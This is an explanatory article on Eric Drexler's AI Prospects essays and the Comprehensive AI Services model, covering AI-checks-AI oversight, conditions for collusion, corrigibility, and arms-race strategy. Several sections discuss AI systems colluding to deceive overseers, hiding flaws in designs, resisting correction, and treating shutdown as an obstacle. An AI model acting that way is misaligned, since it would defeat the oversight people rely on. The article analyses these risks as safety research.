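# AI Prospects: Eric Drexler's Substack on steering advanced AI

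## Where the Substack came from: AI as services, 2019 to 2023

*AI Prospects* is a series of essays on advanced artificial intelligence that Eric Drexler has published on Substack since early 2024. Drexler, an American engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in the essays that people can use very capable AI for large projects without building autonomous machines to run them. He laid most of the groundwork for that claim before starting the Substack, chiefly in a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University where his office was next to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's.

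Drexler, born in 1955, became known for his work on atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which arrays of nanoscale devices would build things by guiding molecules into contact. According to *Eric Drexler*, a biography on the Effective Altruism website, he set out the principles in a 1981 paper and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He based that book on his doctoral thesis at MIT, and he also wrote a popular introduction, *Engines of Creation*, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

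His interest in AI safety goes back nearly as far. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, discussed the subject with him around 1990 and told him to write up his ideas. Drexler recalled this, with some embarrassment at the delay, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk at a London conference. By 2015 he was looking for safe ways to use superintelligent problem-solving, the subject of *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015). From December 2016 to November 2018 he circulated a series of Google Docs, largely in response to arguments within the AI safety community. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report with the same title as the talk, collected them.

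### The single agent

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions over time to pursue goals. Drexler concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. In the 2018 talk, he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. By that definition, a self-driving car is an agent.

Superintelligence usually means the ability to outperform any person at any task. Drexler thinks this definition conflates learning with competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because they can already solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two, since a trained system can do its job without learning anything more.

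Drexler set out to replace the picture of superintelligence as a single agent. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, producing an "intelligence explosion". In the usual telling, this happens inside one agent that rewrites itself, becomes far more capable than everyone else and then pursues whatever goal it has. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the fullest account of why that would be dangerous, based on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming smarter, improving their technology and gaining resources. Minsky had a version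 of the second thesis around 1990, in which a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess has a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

Drexler accepts both theses and uses one to limit the other. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence and stopping. Bostrom's argument for convergence applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. A system with a small job, a deadline and a budget gains nothing by acquiring a data center, and developers who optimize it for quality and cost will tend to train out such behavior.

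This shows that a superintelligent system could have bounded goals, but not that training on bounded tasks reliably produces such a system. For that, Drexler relies on the selection pressure that developers apply, an argument he reworked in 2025. He also accepts that something like the convergent subgoals will appear across an economy full of AI services, because useful software survives and competition improves it. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows toward light, and thinks it is a mistake to infer a single will behind them.

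### Services that develop services

Drexler calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that somebody wants done, with a limited result and limited time and resources. His favorite example is translation. A translation system better than any human would need to know chemistry to translate chemistry books, and a great deal about history and human motives to translate everything else, perhaps all at a superhuman level. Mathematically, it would still be a function from strings of characters to strings of characters, and its job would end once it produced the translation. Such a system could have vast knowledge of the world without having any plans for it.

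Building the translator also breaks down into tasks: interpreting the client's request, asking about unclear points, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, then monitoring and upgrading it. AI can take over each of these as a service. A collection of services can meet any new demand if one of them is developing new services. Drexler considers such a collection general intelligence, though no component of it can do everything. In the talk, he said the "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

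Drexler argued that advances in AI would allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research they still did by hand. He expected progress to accelerate because each gain in automating AI research would speed up the next. When he wrote, researchers had already used machine learning to find better neural network designs and training procedures than human specialists had found.

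No system in this loop modifies itself. One service improves a training algorithm, another designs chips, and a third builds benchmarks, all adding to a shared stock of technology. Drexler considers a single autonomous agent with all these abilities harder to build and no more useful. He therefore expected self-modifying agents to arrive late, if at all, when superintelligent services would already be available to contain them. He also thought fast research was compatible with human control, because basic work on algorithms needs little supervision, and applications need human guidance anyway to give users what they want.

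The syllogism is hard to fault if one grants its first premise, but it shows only that a self-improving agent is unnecessary. People might still build one. Drexler also recognized that services could do harm. He gave the hypothetical example of a learning system with full access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts, which might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Overall, he thought the problem of what AI systems might choose to do was more tractable than that of what people might choose to do with them.

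### Why the systems might not collude

If one of these services is superintelligent and nobody knows whether to trust it, the natural remedy is to have other AI systems check its answers. The old objection is that superintelligent systems would recognize the arrangement and cooperate against the humans. Drexler answers this objection in Section 20 of the 2019 report. His Substack post *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) revises the answer by adding a condition on communication.

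Drexler treats the components as actors who might gain by deceiving people together, and asks what would make that a losing strategy. If one system proposes a design with a hidden flaw, the deception works only if every critic keeps quiet, and a critic trained to find flaws has a reason to report it. The systems cannot confer, cannot see whether the others keep to the bargain, and will not meet again, so they cannot reward loyalty or punish betrayal. He lists the conditions in pairs and adds that engineers have their own reasons to prefer the safe option in each.

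| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Varied critics catch more errors |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
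| Communication | Free between any pair | A few narrow channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Decisions | Repeated and observable | One-off and mostly unseen | A fixed model with no memory gives stable results |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the whole situation | Each system knows only part | Each task needs only its own information |

In the worst case, superintelligent systems each deduce from slight evidence that others like them exist, and all arrive by reasoning at the same conspiracy without communicating. Drexler replies that systems this good at inference would also deduce that systems unlike themselves exist, some of them serving as judges and competitors, and would conclude that conspiracy is risky. His reply is fair if the other systems really are different, but much weaker if there are only two of them or they are near copies. The whole argument also assumes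 that developers can control what information reaches each system, which Drexler takes to follow from the nature of digital technology.

### How different are the components?

In 2019 Drexler expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, as Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, developers now train one large general model, a foundation model, and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. He illustrated the economics with invented numbers. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If general ability costs $999 billion once and each task another $1 billion, they will go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Few firms can afford the initial cost, so most important AI systems will be built on a handful of base models, and faults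 in a base model may carry over to the systems built on it throughout the economy. Barnett thought central control over the base models might roughly make up for this, and he still agreed with much of CAIS.

Common descent complicates the collusion argument, because shared history is one of the conditions that help systems collude, and economic pressures now make it the default. Drexler (2023) responded in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, a section-by-section update of the report. He answered that developers can make copies of a capable model diverge through further training and through prompts, the instructions a model receives, and that memory and communication between models remain optional. In the discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critic doubted that this divergence goes deep enough, because copies of one model have the same memories and, apart from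 what the prompt adds, the same values. Barnett granted the shared memories but thought it mattered that values could vary with the prompt, and he expected pressure for specialization to restore some modularity.

Subliminal learning makes the problem harder. Owain Evans, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Truthful AI, and his coauthors use the term for their finding that a language model can pass behavioral traits to other models through hidden signals in data, even when the data are only numbers. Drexler's own update named the use of language models to generate training data for language models as the most striking case of AI speeding up AI research. That practice could pass one model's traits to the model that is supposed to check it.

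Two critics with the same blind spot will both pass the same bad plan, even if neither intends to deceive and there is no bargain for a defector to break. Base models of separate origin would help with both collusion and shared blind spots, and a participant in the thread under Barnett's post suggested having one company's model check another's. But somebody has to pay for that precaution. On this one condition, ordinary engineering favors reusing the best available model, so Drexler's claim that good practice and safety coincide looks weakest here.

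### Building a factory

In 2023 Drexler turned the idea of AI as services into a way of organizing large projects, which he called the open agency model and has since also called the agency architecture. "Agency" here means an organization with divided roles, like a government agency or a travel agency. The model suits jobs that combine many skills over months or years, and one of his examples is building a factory.

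A company that wants a factory would first ask several generative models for plans, with the budget, the deadline and perhaps a rough sketch in the prompt. The models compete to produce good proposals and to criticize one another's, and most of what they write is discarded. People then choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialized agents carry it out in small steps, such as ordering equipment or scheduling contractors, each with its own budget and timetable. Separate systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to the people in charge, who can change the plan.

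The four roles are proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing, and only choosing belongs to humans. The model leaves open what fills each role. One very capable system could in principle serve in all four, so the scheme doesn't depend on keeping the AI weak. Drexler doesn't want to use the scheme everywhere. For tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game, a single agent may be both efficient and safe.

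The design bears on what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would mean failing at the old one. Drexler replies that a planning model treats a goal as a prompt and has no stake in earlier prompts. Also, any sensible plan for a factory allows for revisions when costs rise or a supplier fails. Since planning already includes correction, he concludes that corrigibility is "inherent, not a challenge".

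That conclusion seems too hasty. A revision clause ensures there is a procedure for correction and removes the conflict between finishing the job and accepting new instructions, but it can't guarantee that every system carrying out the plan will comply with a revision or that the monitors will report honestly. For those, Drexler has to rely on the argument against collusion. Human organizations, which he uses as his model, also write reviews into their plans and can still be very hard to redirect.

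People can convey only limited information about what they want by choosing among plans. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand plans and 32 for four billion. A factory plan contains many thousands of bits, so if people only chose among plans, nearly all the content would come from the machines. In his 2018 talk, Drexler described decision-makers who also state which trade-offs they will accept and ask for options within those limits. Every later revision adds information. How much control people keep depends a good deal on how much of this back-and-forth they have time for.

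### Would people stop at services?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent agents, stated the best-known objection in 2022. He argued that splitting AI into separate services would either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or put enough general intelligence inside one of them to raise the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Soares was writing against an "imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler.

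When somebody quoted the passage in a later forum thread, Drexler replied that it confused two of his ideas. His case against collusion is that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up, and it does not assume limited intelligence. This answers the charge of weakness, because it sets no limit on how strong the services can be. On the other half of the dilemma, Drexler in effect concedes that one service may well contain an untrustworthy mind, but he relies on the others to catch it. That works as long as the dangerous system can act only through proposals that others review. Soares also expected general systems built outside any such arrangement to race ahead before people equipped with services could do anything about them, and Drexler's reply does not address this.

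The widely read blogger Scott Alexander was friendlier in *Book Review* (2019), his account of the report, and ended on the same point. He found the translation example persuasive and was annoyed with himself for not having thought of it. But he wondered whether services could handle tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, which seem to require common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler holds that a system with such broad understanding can still be a service.

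Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services, since the obvious way to teach a machine about the world is to let it act in a simulated one, much as humans evolved by acting in the real one. Later developments favored Drexler's view. As he noted in the 2023 update, language models gained broad knowledge mostly from text, with little or no learning through action. Alexander's question about whether thinking is possible without agency is still a good one, given that a good thinker constantly decides what to read next and whom to ask. He also expected pressure to build agents if an agent that acts on plans is more effective than a service that hands them to a human. He knew that Drexler disagreed but could not see why.

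Drexler argues that there is little incentive to build a general agent, because a full range of services, including task-focused agents, already delivers whatever one could. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger sympathetic to CAIS, tested this against the way companies grow. The owner of a pizza chain can micromanage a few hundred employees, but with thousands he has to delegate, and he wants staff who can balance goals for themselves. An investor with stakes in many industries stops giving instructions and rewards profit instead. Supervision takes attention at every stage, and people reduce it by handing over broader goals. Chess supports the same conclusion. Teams of humans and computers did well for about a decade, until the human became mostly a liability. McCluskey guessed that human-level services would arrive between a few months and ten years before general systems with broad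 goals, and he treated CAIS as a way to gain time.

By 2023 Drexler had moved somewhat closer to his critics' views. In the update he wrote that language models suggest general agents are easier to reach than he had thought, and that their development "seems likely" even though services reduce their value. He also granted that language models had weakened his argument that packing many abilities into one system is too complex to be worthwhile, though not decisively. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more useful or safer, and he attributed the drive to build them to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. He expected the main danger to come from people who use AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

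## Launch and strategy essays, 2024 to spring 2025: abundance, transparency and arms races

In his opening post, *Rethinking Our Options* (early 2024, revised June 2025), Drexler says the series aims to understand what AI will make possible so that people can rethink their goals. He thinks competition leaves governments and companies fewer near-term options than they appear to have, but that AI will later open up choices that hardly anyone is planning for. If rivals saw those choices early enough, some interests that now seem opposed might turn out to be compatible.

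The Substack's subtitle changed at least twice. It was "Toward Global Goal Convergence" on March 31, 2024, when Drexler emailed subscribers *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024). By June 2025 he had replaced "Convergence" with "Alignment". A later subtitle, "Understanding Options in a Hypercapable World", describes the method and no longer names the hoped-for result. It appears in readers' comments on his January 2026 synthesis, under the LessWrong post *How and why to read Drexler on AI*.

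Drexler's method is to assume success and work out what it would require. He calls this conditional analysis in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 synthesis. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* he denies being an optimist and says that odds are for spectators, while participants weigh options. The method is good for finding possibilities that a forecaster would overlook, but less helpful for deciding how much effort each one deserves. Drexler's own case against an arms race also depends heavily on the odds of winning one.

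He also picks premises that policy analysts are likely to accept. Drexler still believes in the nanotechnology he became known for, but in the March 2024 essay he tells readers they can ignore it for most practical purposes. Better robots, cheaper production and automated research support similar conclusions, and people can discuss them without first settling an old argument about molecular machinery.

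### From design to deployment

The central concept of the early essays is implementation capacity, the ability to create complex systems and put them to use at scale. Drexler, in *The Platform*, divides the work into five overlapping stages:

- Design turns vague aims into specifications and compares alternatives.
- Development builds and tests prototypes.
- Production makes the physical product in quantity.
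- Deployment distributes it, installs it and puts it to use.
- Adaptation changes the system in light of experience, which may mean going back to design.

AI could speed up every stage, and the gains would compound because the same process also produces factories and machine tools. One of Drexler's examples is a continuous-motion assembly machine that can put together more than 300 million copies of a product a year but do nothing else. Such machines are faster and cheaper than robots. If AI made them easy to design, manufacturers could use them for many more products.

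Drexler (2025) argues in *The Bypass Principle* that AI will often go around obstacles it can't remove, including the people, institutions and rules that stall real projects. AI can automate a growing share of programmers' work without replacing them. It can also collect requirements from many users at once, while human developers hold one meeting after another. A manufacturer that refuses to change can lose its business to a new one, because customers care about the parts they receive, not how the supplier operates. Companies can also design products to comply with regulations from the start, or move the work to another country.

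That last route should worry anyone who relies on regulation for safety. Drexler acknowledges the danger, remarking that obstacles to achievement "have also blocked folly". His evidence that bottlenecks in research are giving way is thin. He cites scientists at Los Alamos who had worked with an OpenAI model for several days and reported good to excellent gains in their own productivity.

Drexler points out that automating 90 percent of a production system could make human effort go about ten times as far, and he considers it a distraction to dwell on the other 10 percent. But his argument about abundance uses a thousandfold expansion. For human effort to go a thousand times as far, the part that still needs people has to shrink to 0.1 percent, so the work that is hard to automate matters a great deal.

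Software is his strongest example. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. Engineers have used them on compilers and operating systems, but experts are scarce and the proofs take a lot of labor. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, Drexler (2024) expects AI to generate the code and its proof together. A small, simple program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code. Because the proof either passes or fails, the task suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, as AI systems did with Go. Failed attempts lengthen the search but leave no errors in the finished product, and each success supplies training data.

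Researchers were already working on this. Drexler cited Clover, a method for generating verifiable code, and a proposal from Atlas Computing for AI tools that also help write specifications. In a note to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he added DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In that system, a 671-billion-parameter model breaks a theorem into subgoals, a 7-billion-parameter model searches for their proofs, and the proof language Lean is used to check them.

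A proof covers only what is in the specification, and it holds only if the hardware works. Attackers can exploit electrical effects between memory cells to corrupt data, or tamper with a chip while it is being made. Drexler acknowledges both problems. Some requirements are easy to agree on, for example that a program shouldn't crash or let intruders in. For new functions, he wants AI systems to question users, simulate the proposed behavior and point out unintended consequences. Where the stakes are high, he expects institutions to deliberate formally over the specification. Much of the delay would then move from writing the code to deciding what it should do, which people can't do at machine speed.

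Factories are harder still. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but argued that even this would run into physical and practical limits on building hardware and doing biological experiments, so the world would not change in seconds or days. Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. This criticism applies more directly to Drexler. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it concretely and assuming a given level of AI before working out the difficulty.

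Drexler uses the same kind of conditional reasoning but mostly skips the last part. His five stages show where the time goes in building a chip plant, for example, but not how much of it AI could save. By May 2025 he was listing robotics, self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons among the areas with unexpected delays, and he did expect manufacturing to advance later than software. His strategy can still work if production grows slowly, provided that governments believe in the eventual abundance soon enough for it to affect their choices.

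### Why a bigger pie might keep the peace

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) returned to an argument from his 2018 talk of the same title. When two actors divide a fixed quantity of resources, each can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but grabbing 90 percent of it is still very tempting. If it grows a thousandfold, the difference between a half share and a 90 percent share looks small next to the gain both would risk by fighting.

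Whether a gain looks small depends on how one measures value. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

He gives no odds, but a simple example that isn't in his essay supplies some. Suppose that two rivals each hold half of one unit, and the total is about to grow to *T* units. Each can accept an equal share, *T*/2, or gamble on taking 90 percent. A gambler who loses keeps only the original half unit. With logarithmic utility, the gamble pays if the probability of winning, *p*, satisfies

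*p* ln(0.9*T*) + (1 − *p*) ln(0.5) > ln(*T*/2),

which simplifies to *p* > ln *T* / ln(1.8*T*). The table gives the threshold for three cases and compares it with linear utility, under which every additional dollar is worth the same.

| Case | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Total doubles | 54% | 38% |
| Total grows a thousandfold | 92% | 56% |
| Total doubles, but the loser keeps only a thousandth of its original half unit | 93% | 56% |

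Abundance discourages gambling, as Drexler says, but most of the effect disappears if a government values resources in proportion to their quantity. The third case shows that fear of ruin can also discourage gambling. A state that expects a lost war to destroy it has good reason for caution even if the economy only doubles. Drexler also cites the harm from conflict as a reason to share. This may be the stronger of the two arguments, since it doesn't require anyone to believe in a thousandfold expansion.

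Drexler limits the argument to a single large move. Ten successive doublings also multiply the total by about a thousand, but if the rivals share equally and then decide again each time, the threshold is 54 percent at every step, because logarithmic utility depends only on ratios and these are the same in each round. Since governments do make decisions year by year, the argument works only if leaders see the whole expansion as one prize that they could lose, and Drexler says that perspective matters. He observes that someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

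People also want some things for the rank they confer. A country that wants the largest economy isn't satisfied by growth that leaves it second. Drexler thinks abundance softens this, because large differences in wealth can coexist with high living standards for everyone, but he admits that the desire for power over others is still a problem. Fear of a rival's power is also a problem. A richer world can build more weapons, and a state that would happily live on 10 percent of the new wealth may not feel safe if its enemy has the other 90. Drexler asserts that defense can be stable even when resources are unequal, but leaves the explanation to other essays, which have to show how rivals could check on one another and how each could protect itself.

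### Revealing some facts and keeping others secret

Drexler proposes using structured transparency for verification. This means controlling information so that agreed parties can learn agreed facts while the rest stays secret. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) describes six tools and refers readers to a 2020 paper on the concept, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*.

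Redaction removes names and other identifying details. Rate control limits how many queries investigators can make, which makes mass surveillance impractical. Query filtering restricts what they may ask. Time windows can keep old records sealed or delay the release of tactical information until it has lost its military value. In pattern discovery, AI searches raw data inside a secure system and reports only relevant findings. Revocable permissions let overseers cut off access after an abuse or widen it in an emergency. The system can also split an encryption key among several parties so that a sensitive step requires their approval.

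Drexler combines the tools in a sketch of how a country might search for plots involving hijackings, bombs or biological weapons. AI systems inside the secure boundary can follow any clue but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about the case, and strong evidence gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena does. Formal proofs could help by showing that the reporting channel lets through only what the rules allow.

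Such a proof wouldn't make the AI's suspicions accurate. In a hypothetical country of 300 million people with 1,000 real plotters, a system that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 300,000 false alarms. A tight query budget would protect most of the people wrongly flagged from investigation, but it would also force investigators to choose among cases that are nearly all mistaken.

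As precedents for hostile states, Drexler points to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that allowed inspections of missile sites and production facilities and left silos visible to satellites. He also lists surveillance flights, though governments signed the Open Skies treaty only in 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved, and both the United States and Russia have since left it. These examples show that enemies can benefit from revealing selected facts, but also that they can stop revealing them. Most of them concern large objects at known places, such as missile silos, which are hard to hide or copy. Software is easy to hide and copy, so verifying limits on military AI would probably mean monitoring the hardware it runs on or the weapons it controls.

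Drexler concedes that problems of complexity, reliability and trust grow with the size of the system. Distrustful governments would need to inspect the design and operation of the monitoring system itself. He thinks they could build confidence in stages, with each round of openness making the next easier to accept.

### Racing first and turning later

In a security dilemma, states that would prefer peace may still arm against each other, because the measures each takes to protect itself look threatening to the others. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma's severity depends on whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, and on which kind has the advantage. Drexler (2025) argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that AI can improve both conditions. Verification would distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and expanded production would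 let states deploy defenses in overwhelming numbers.

Drexler (2024) doesn't claim that defensive technology is inherently superior. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the usual idea of defense-dominant technologies misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy offense and defense on roughly similar scales. His plan relies on unequal scales, with rivals agreeing to limit offensive weapons, verify the limits and build far more defenses. None of the essays works this out for a particular weapon. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he offers as a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned", can thwart anything. His example is monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone from making a pandemic organism. Getting the monitors into position is most of the problem, and he admits that such a power to intervene also suggests dystopian prospects.

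Drexler argues in the arms-race essay that even a leading state can't have good grounds for confidence that it would win. New algorithms keep upsetting predictions based on computing power, and AI that speeds up AI research makes the future harder to foresee. States also don't know what their rivals know. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it became public in 2023. Performance in the laboratory is also a poor guide to performance in war, especially when AI on both sides keeps adapting.

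Becoming confident could be even more dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed it was about to lose the race for good might strike first. Drexler mentions high-altitude nuclear explosions off a coast. Their electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centers far inland without directly killing anyone, and a desperate government might hope its enemy would respond only in kind. His rule of thumb is that "if a strategy calls for subjugating a nuclear superpower, consider less risky alternatives".

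Uncertainty can also push governments toward competition, because a government that can't tell what its rival is building has a reason to build more itself. Drexler recognizes that under deep uncertainty, a policy of deterrence becomes hard to distinguish from a bid for superiority. An article he cites from *War on the Rocks* defends an arms race in Asia, arguing that past arms races were more benign than people assume. He replies that this argument applies to gradual, predictable competition, and that AI development is neither.

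Drexler considers it unrealistic to reverse current policy, so he proposes changing course later. In his scenario, states keep competing for now while analysts prepare contingency plans and experts from rival countries talk unofficially. Mounting risks eventually break the old consensus, and governments adopt the prepared plans. They verify one another's first steps, redirect military industry toward defense and become secure without giving up their independence. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies would keep large roles, which might make them less likely to oppose the change.

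Drexler expects provably secure software to come first, followed by structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity, and finally verifiable defenses on an overwhelming scale, which depend on everything before them. This order makes the timing difficult. Cyberweapons and engineered viruses don't require a transformed manufacturing base, so there could be a long and dangerous period in which new means of attack exist and the promised defenses don't. A pivot would have to begin during that period, when states could verify promises but not yet rely on the defenses.

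*Coercive Cooperation* is about how to get a reluctant rival to join. Drexler represents the choice with stylized payoffs, listed here with A's first and B's second.

| | B seeks cooperation | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks cooperation | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| A seeks domination | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

He argues that states with mutual confidence, making informed and rational choices, would cooperate, and that they don't because they assume mutual defense can't work. But his payoffs give them another reason not to cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by cooperating but has a chance of winning if it competes. If the uncertain race is worth zero on average, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, so believing that the other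 will cooperate doesn't solve it.

Verification could deter cheating by making it more likely to fail. If a state caught cheating falls back into an arms race worth zero, cheating is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 95 percent, so inspectors could miss a good deal and still deter it. But this result depends on the small gap between the value of cooperation, 95, and that of successful cheating, 100, which Drexler takes from his argument about abundance. If cooperation were worth only 50, cheating would be worthwhile whenever it was more likely than not to succeed. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory.

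The coercion in the title means pressing a rival toward an arrangement that benefits both sides. Drexler borrows the distinction between threats and warnings from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat is a promise to punish, which can be hard to believe because carrying it out may also hurt the side that made it. A warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. "If you attack us, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, while promising a nuclear strike in response to an attack on an ally is a threat. Drexler wants states to rely mainly on warnings that an unrestrained AI race endangers everyone, backed by open technical analysis that the rival can check.

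The distinction is harder to maintain when the state giving the warning is also racing. That state can reduce the danger by slowing down, so its rival may well take the warning as a threat. Drexler adds that a state which understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it reveals possible hostile intent, and that more intense military preparation would be a natural response. But other states would find it very hard to tell such a state from one that honestly doubts the defenses would work, and Drexler himself puts failure to understand their feasibility first among the obstacles to cooperation.

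## Essays of 2025: what AI wants and where its knowledge is kept

The strategy essays treat AI as something that governments and companies use. If AI systems had ambitions of their own, any deal between rival states would also have to account for what those systems wanted. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he emailed to subscribers on November 21, Drexler (2025) argued that training doesn't give AI systems such ambitions by default. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, because he wants readers to think of intelligence as a resource that people can direct and to stop picturing advanced AI as a creature.

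### What selection favors

Evolution selects whole organisms. Every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so the traits that lasted either helped them do that or came along with traits that did. Drexler thinks this is why people expect intelligence to come with a drive to stay alive, as it does in every animal we know.

Machine learning selects systems for how useful they are, not for whether they continue to exist. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors on tasks such as predicting text or following instructions. Researchers keep the designs, training methods and data that produce useful systems. Even a bad intermediate version contributes something, because the algorithm uses its errors to determine the next adjustment, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing.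 Inventions also spread freely between laboratories, whereas bats could not inherit the wings that evolved in birds.

Drexler thinks the default result is responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when prompted or given a role and has no standing goals. Long projects need lasting knowledge and skills but, he thinks, not a lasting self. For example, a fleet of robots can share parameter updates from their combined experience, so no single robot has to survive for the learning to last. He also repeats his older point that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals.

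Drexler doesn't claim that AI systems never pursue goals. He lists several ways they could come to do so:

- Language models learn from text by people who want to live, gain power and plan ahead, and they can imitate those patterns when the context calls for them.
- Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior.
- Developers can design a system to hold on to its goals.
- Economic pressure can push companies and their AI systems toward maximizing profit, which Drexler considers worse than the others.

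Drexler calls the result contingent agency because it depends on particular conditions, which developers and governments can change. On reinforcement learning, he says that a reward is only a signal to update parameters, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He is right about what a reward is, but that doesn't establish what kind of system the updates produce. Contingent agency could also be common if the most valuable systems are the ones that developers train on long tasks, since reinforcement learning would then be an ordinary route to goal-seeking.

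The January revision adds an argument about the burden of proof. Drexler argues that people who fear AI agents have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he has to show only one way of building capable systems that people can steer. That is correct if the question is whether steerable superintelligence is possible, but the burden shifts if the question is how much danger the world is in, since one dangerous system could do great harm however many safe designs exist.

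Drexler worries most about AI systems that please people. Developers keep what users like, much as breeders did with dogs and cattle, and he fears that this could ruin human judgment, capability and values. Social media algorithms had no goals of their own, yet they have already spread addiction and polarization by holding attention, as companies built them to do. The same danger threatens his agency architecture, in which humans still choose among plans. A planner selected for pleasing people will tend to write plans that people choose, which may not be the best ones.

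### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting?

Nate Soares had argued for nearly the opposite in MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "want" in a behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it threw out the oranges we gave it and fetched apples from the pantry. A big engineering project keeps running into surprises, so a system that can finish one must keep returning to its target after each one, an ability Soares considers almost the same thing as wanting.

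He also claims, with less argument by his own account, that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that was very good at getting around obstacles and aimed at something nobody intended would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

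The claim that skill brings wanting depends largely on how wanting is defined. A critic commenting on the post observed that by the post's definition, a model wants X if it gives good, adaptable advice on getting X when asked, so the user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Drexler would call that responsive agency and could accept it. Developers can also turn such a model into a persistent agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step toward a goal. Whether the wanting then belongs to the model or to the loop that prompts it is a matter of definition, but the loop can do damage either way.

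Soares and Drexler do disagree about unintended targets, because they expect training to produce different things. Soares expects training on long, hard tasks to give the system a persistent target that resists correction, while Drexler expects it to produce skills that the next prompt can redirect. Experiments could help settle this, but the people discussing the post couldn't agree on a test. One of them gave 70 percent odds that by December 2025 AI would write novels as good as those in a typical bookstore and, if so, 85 percent odds that a model as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another replied that nobody yet knew how to measure how tool-like a system is.

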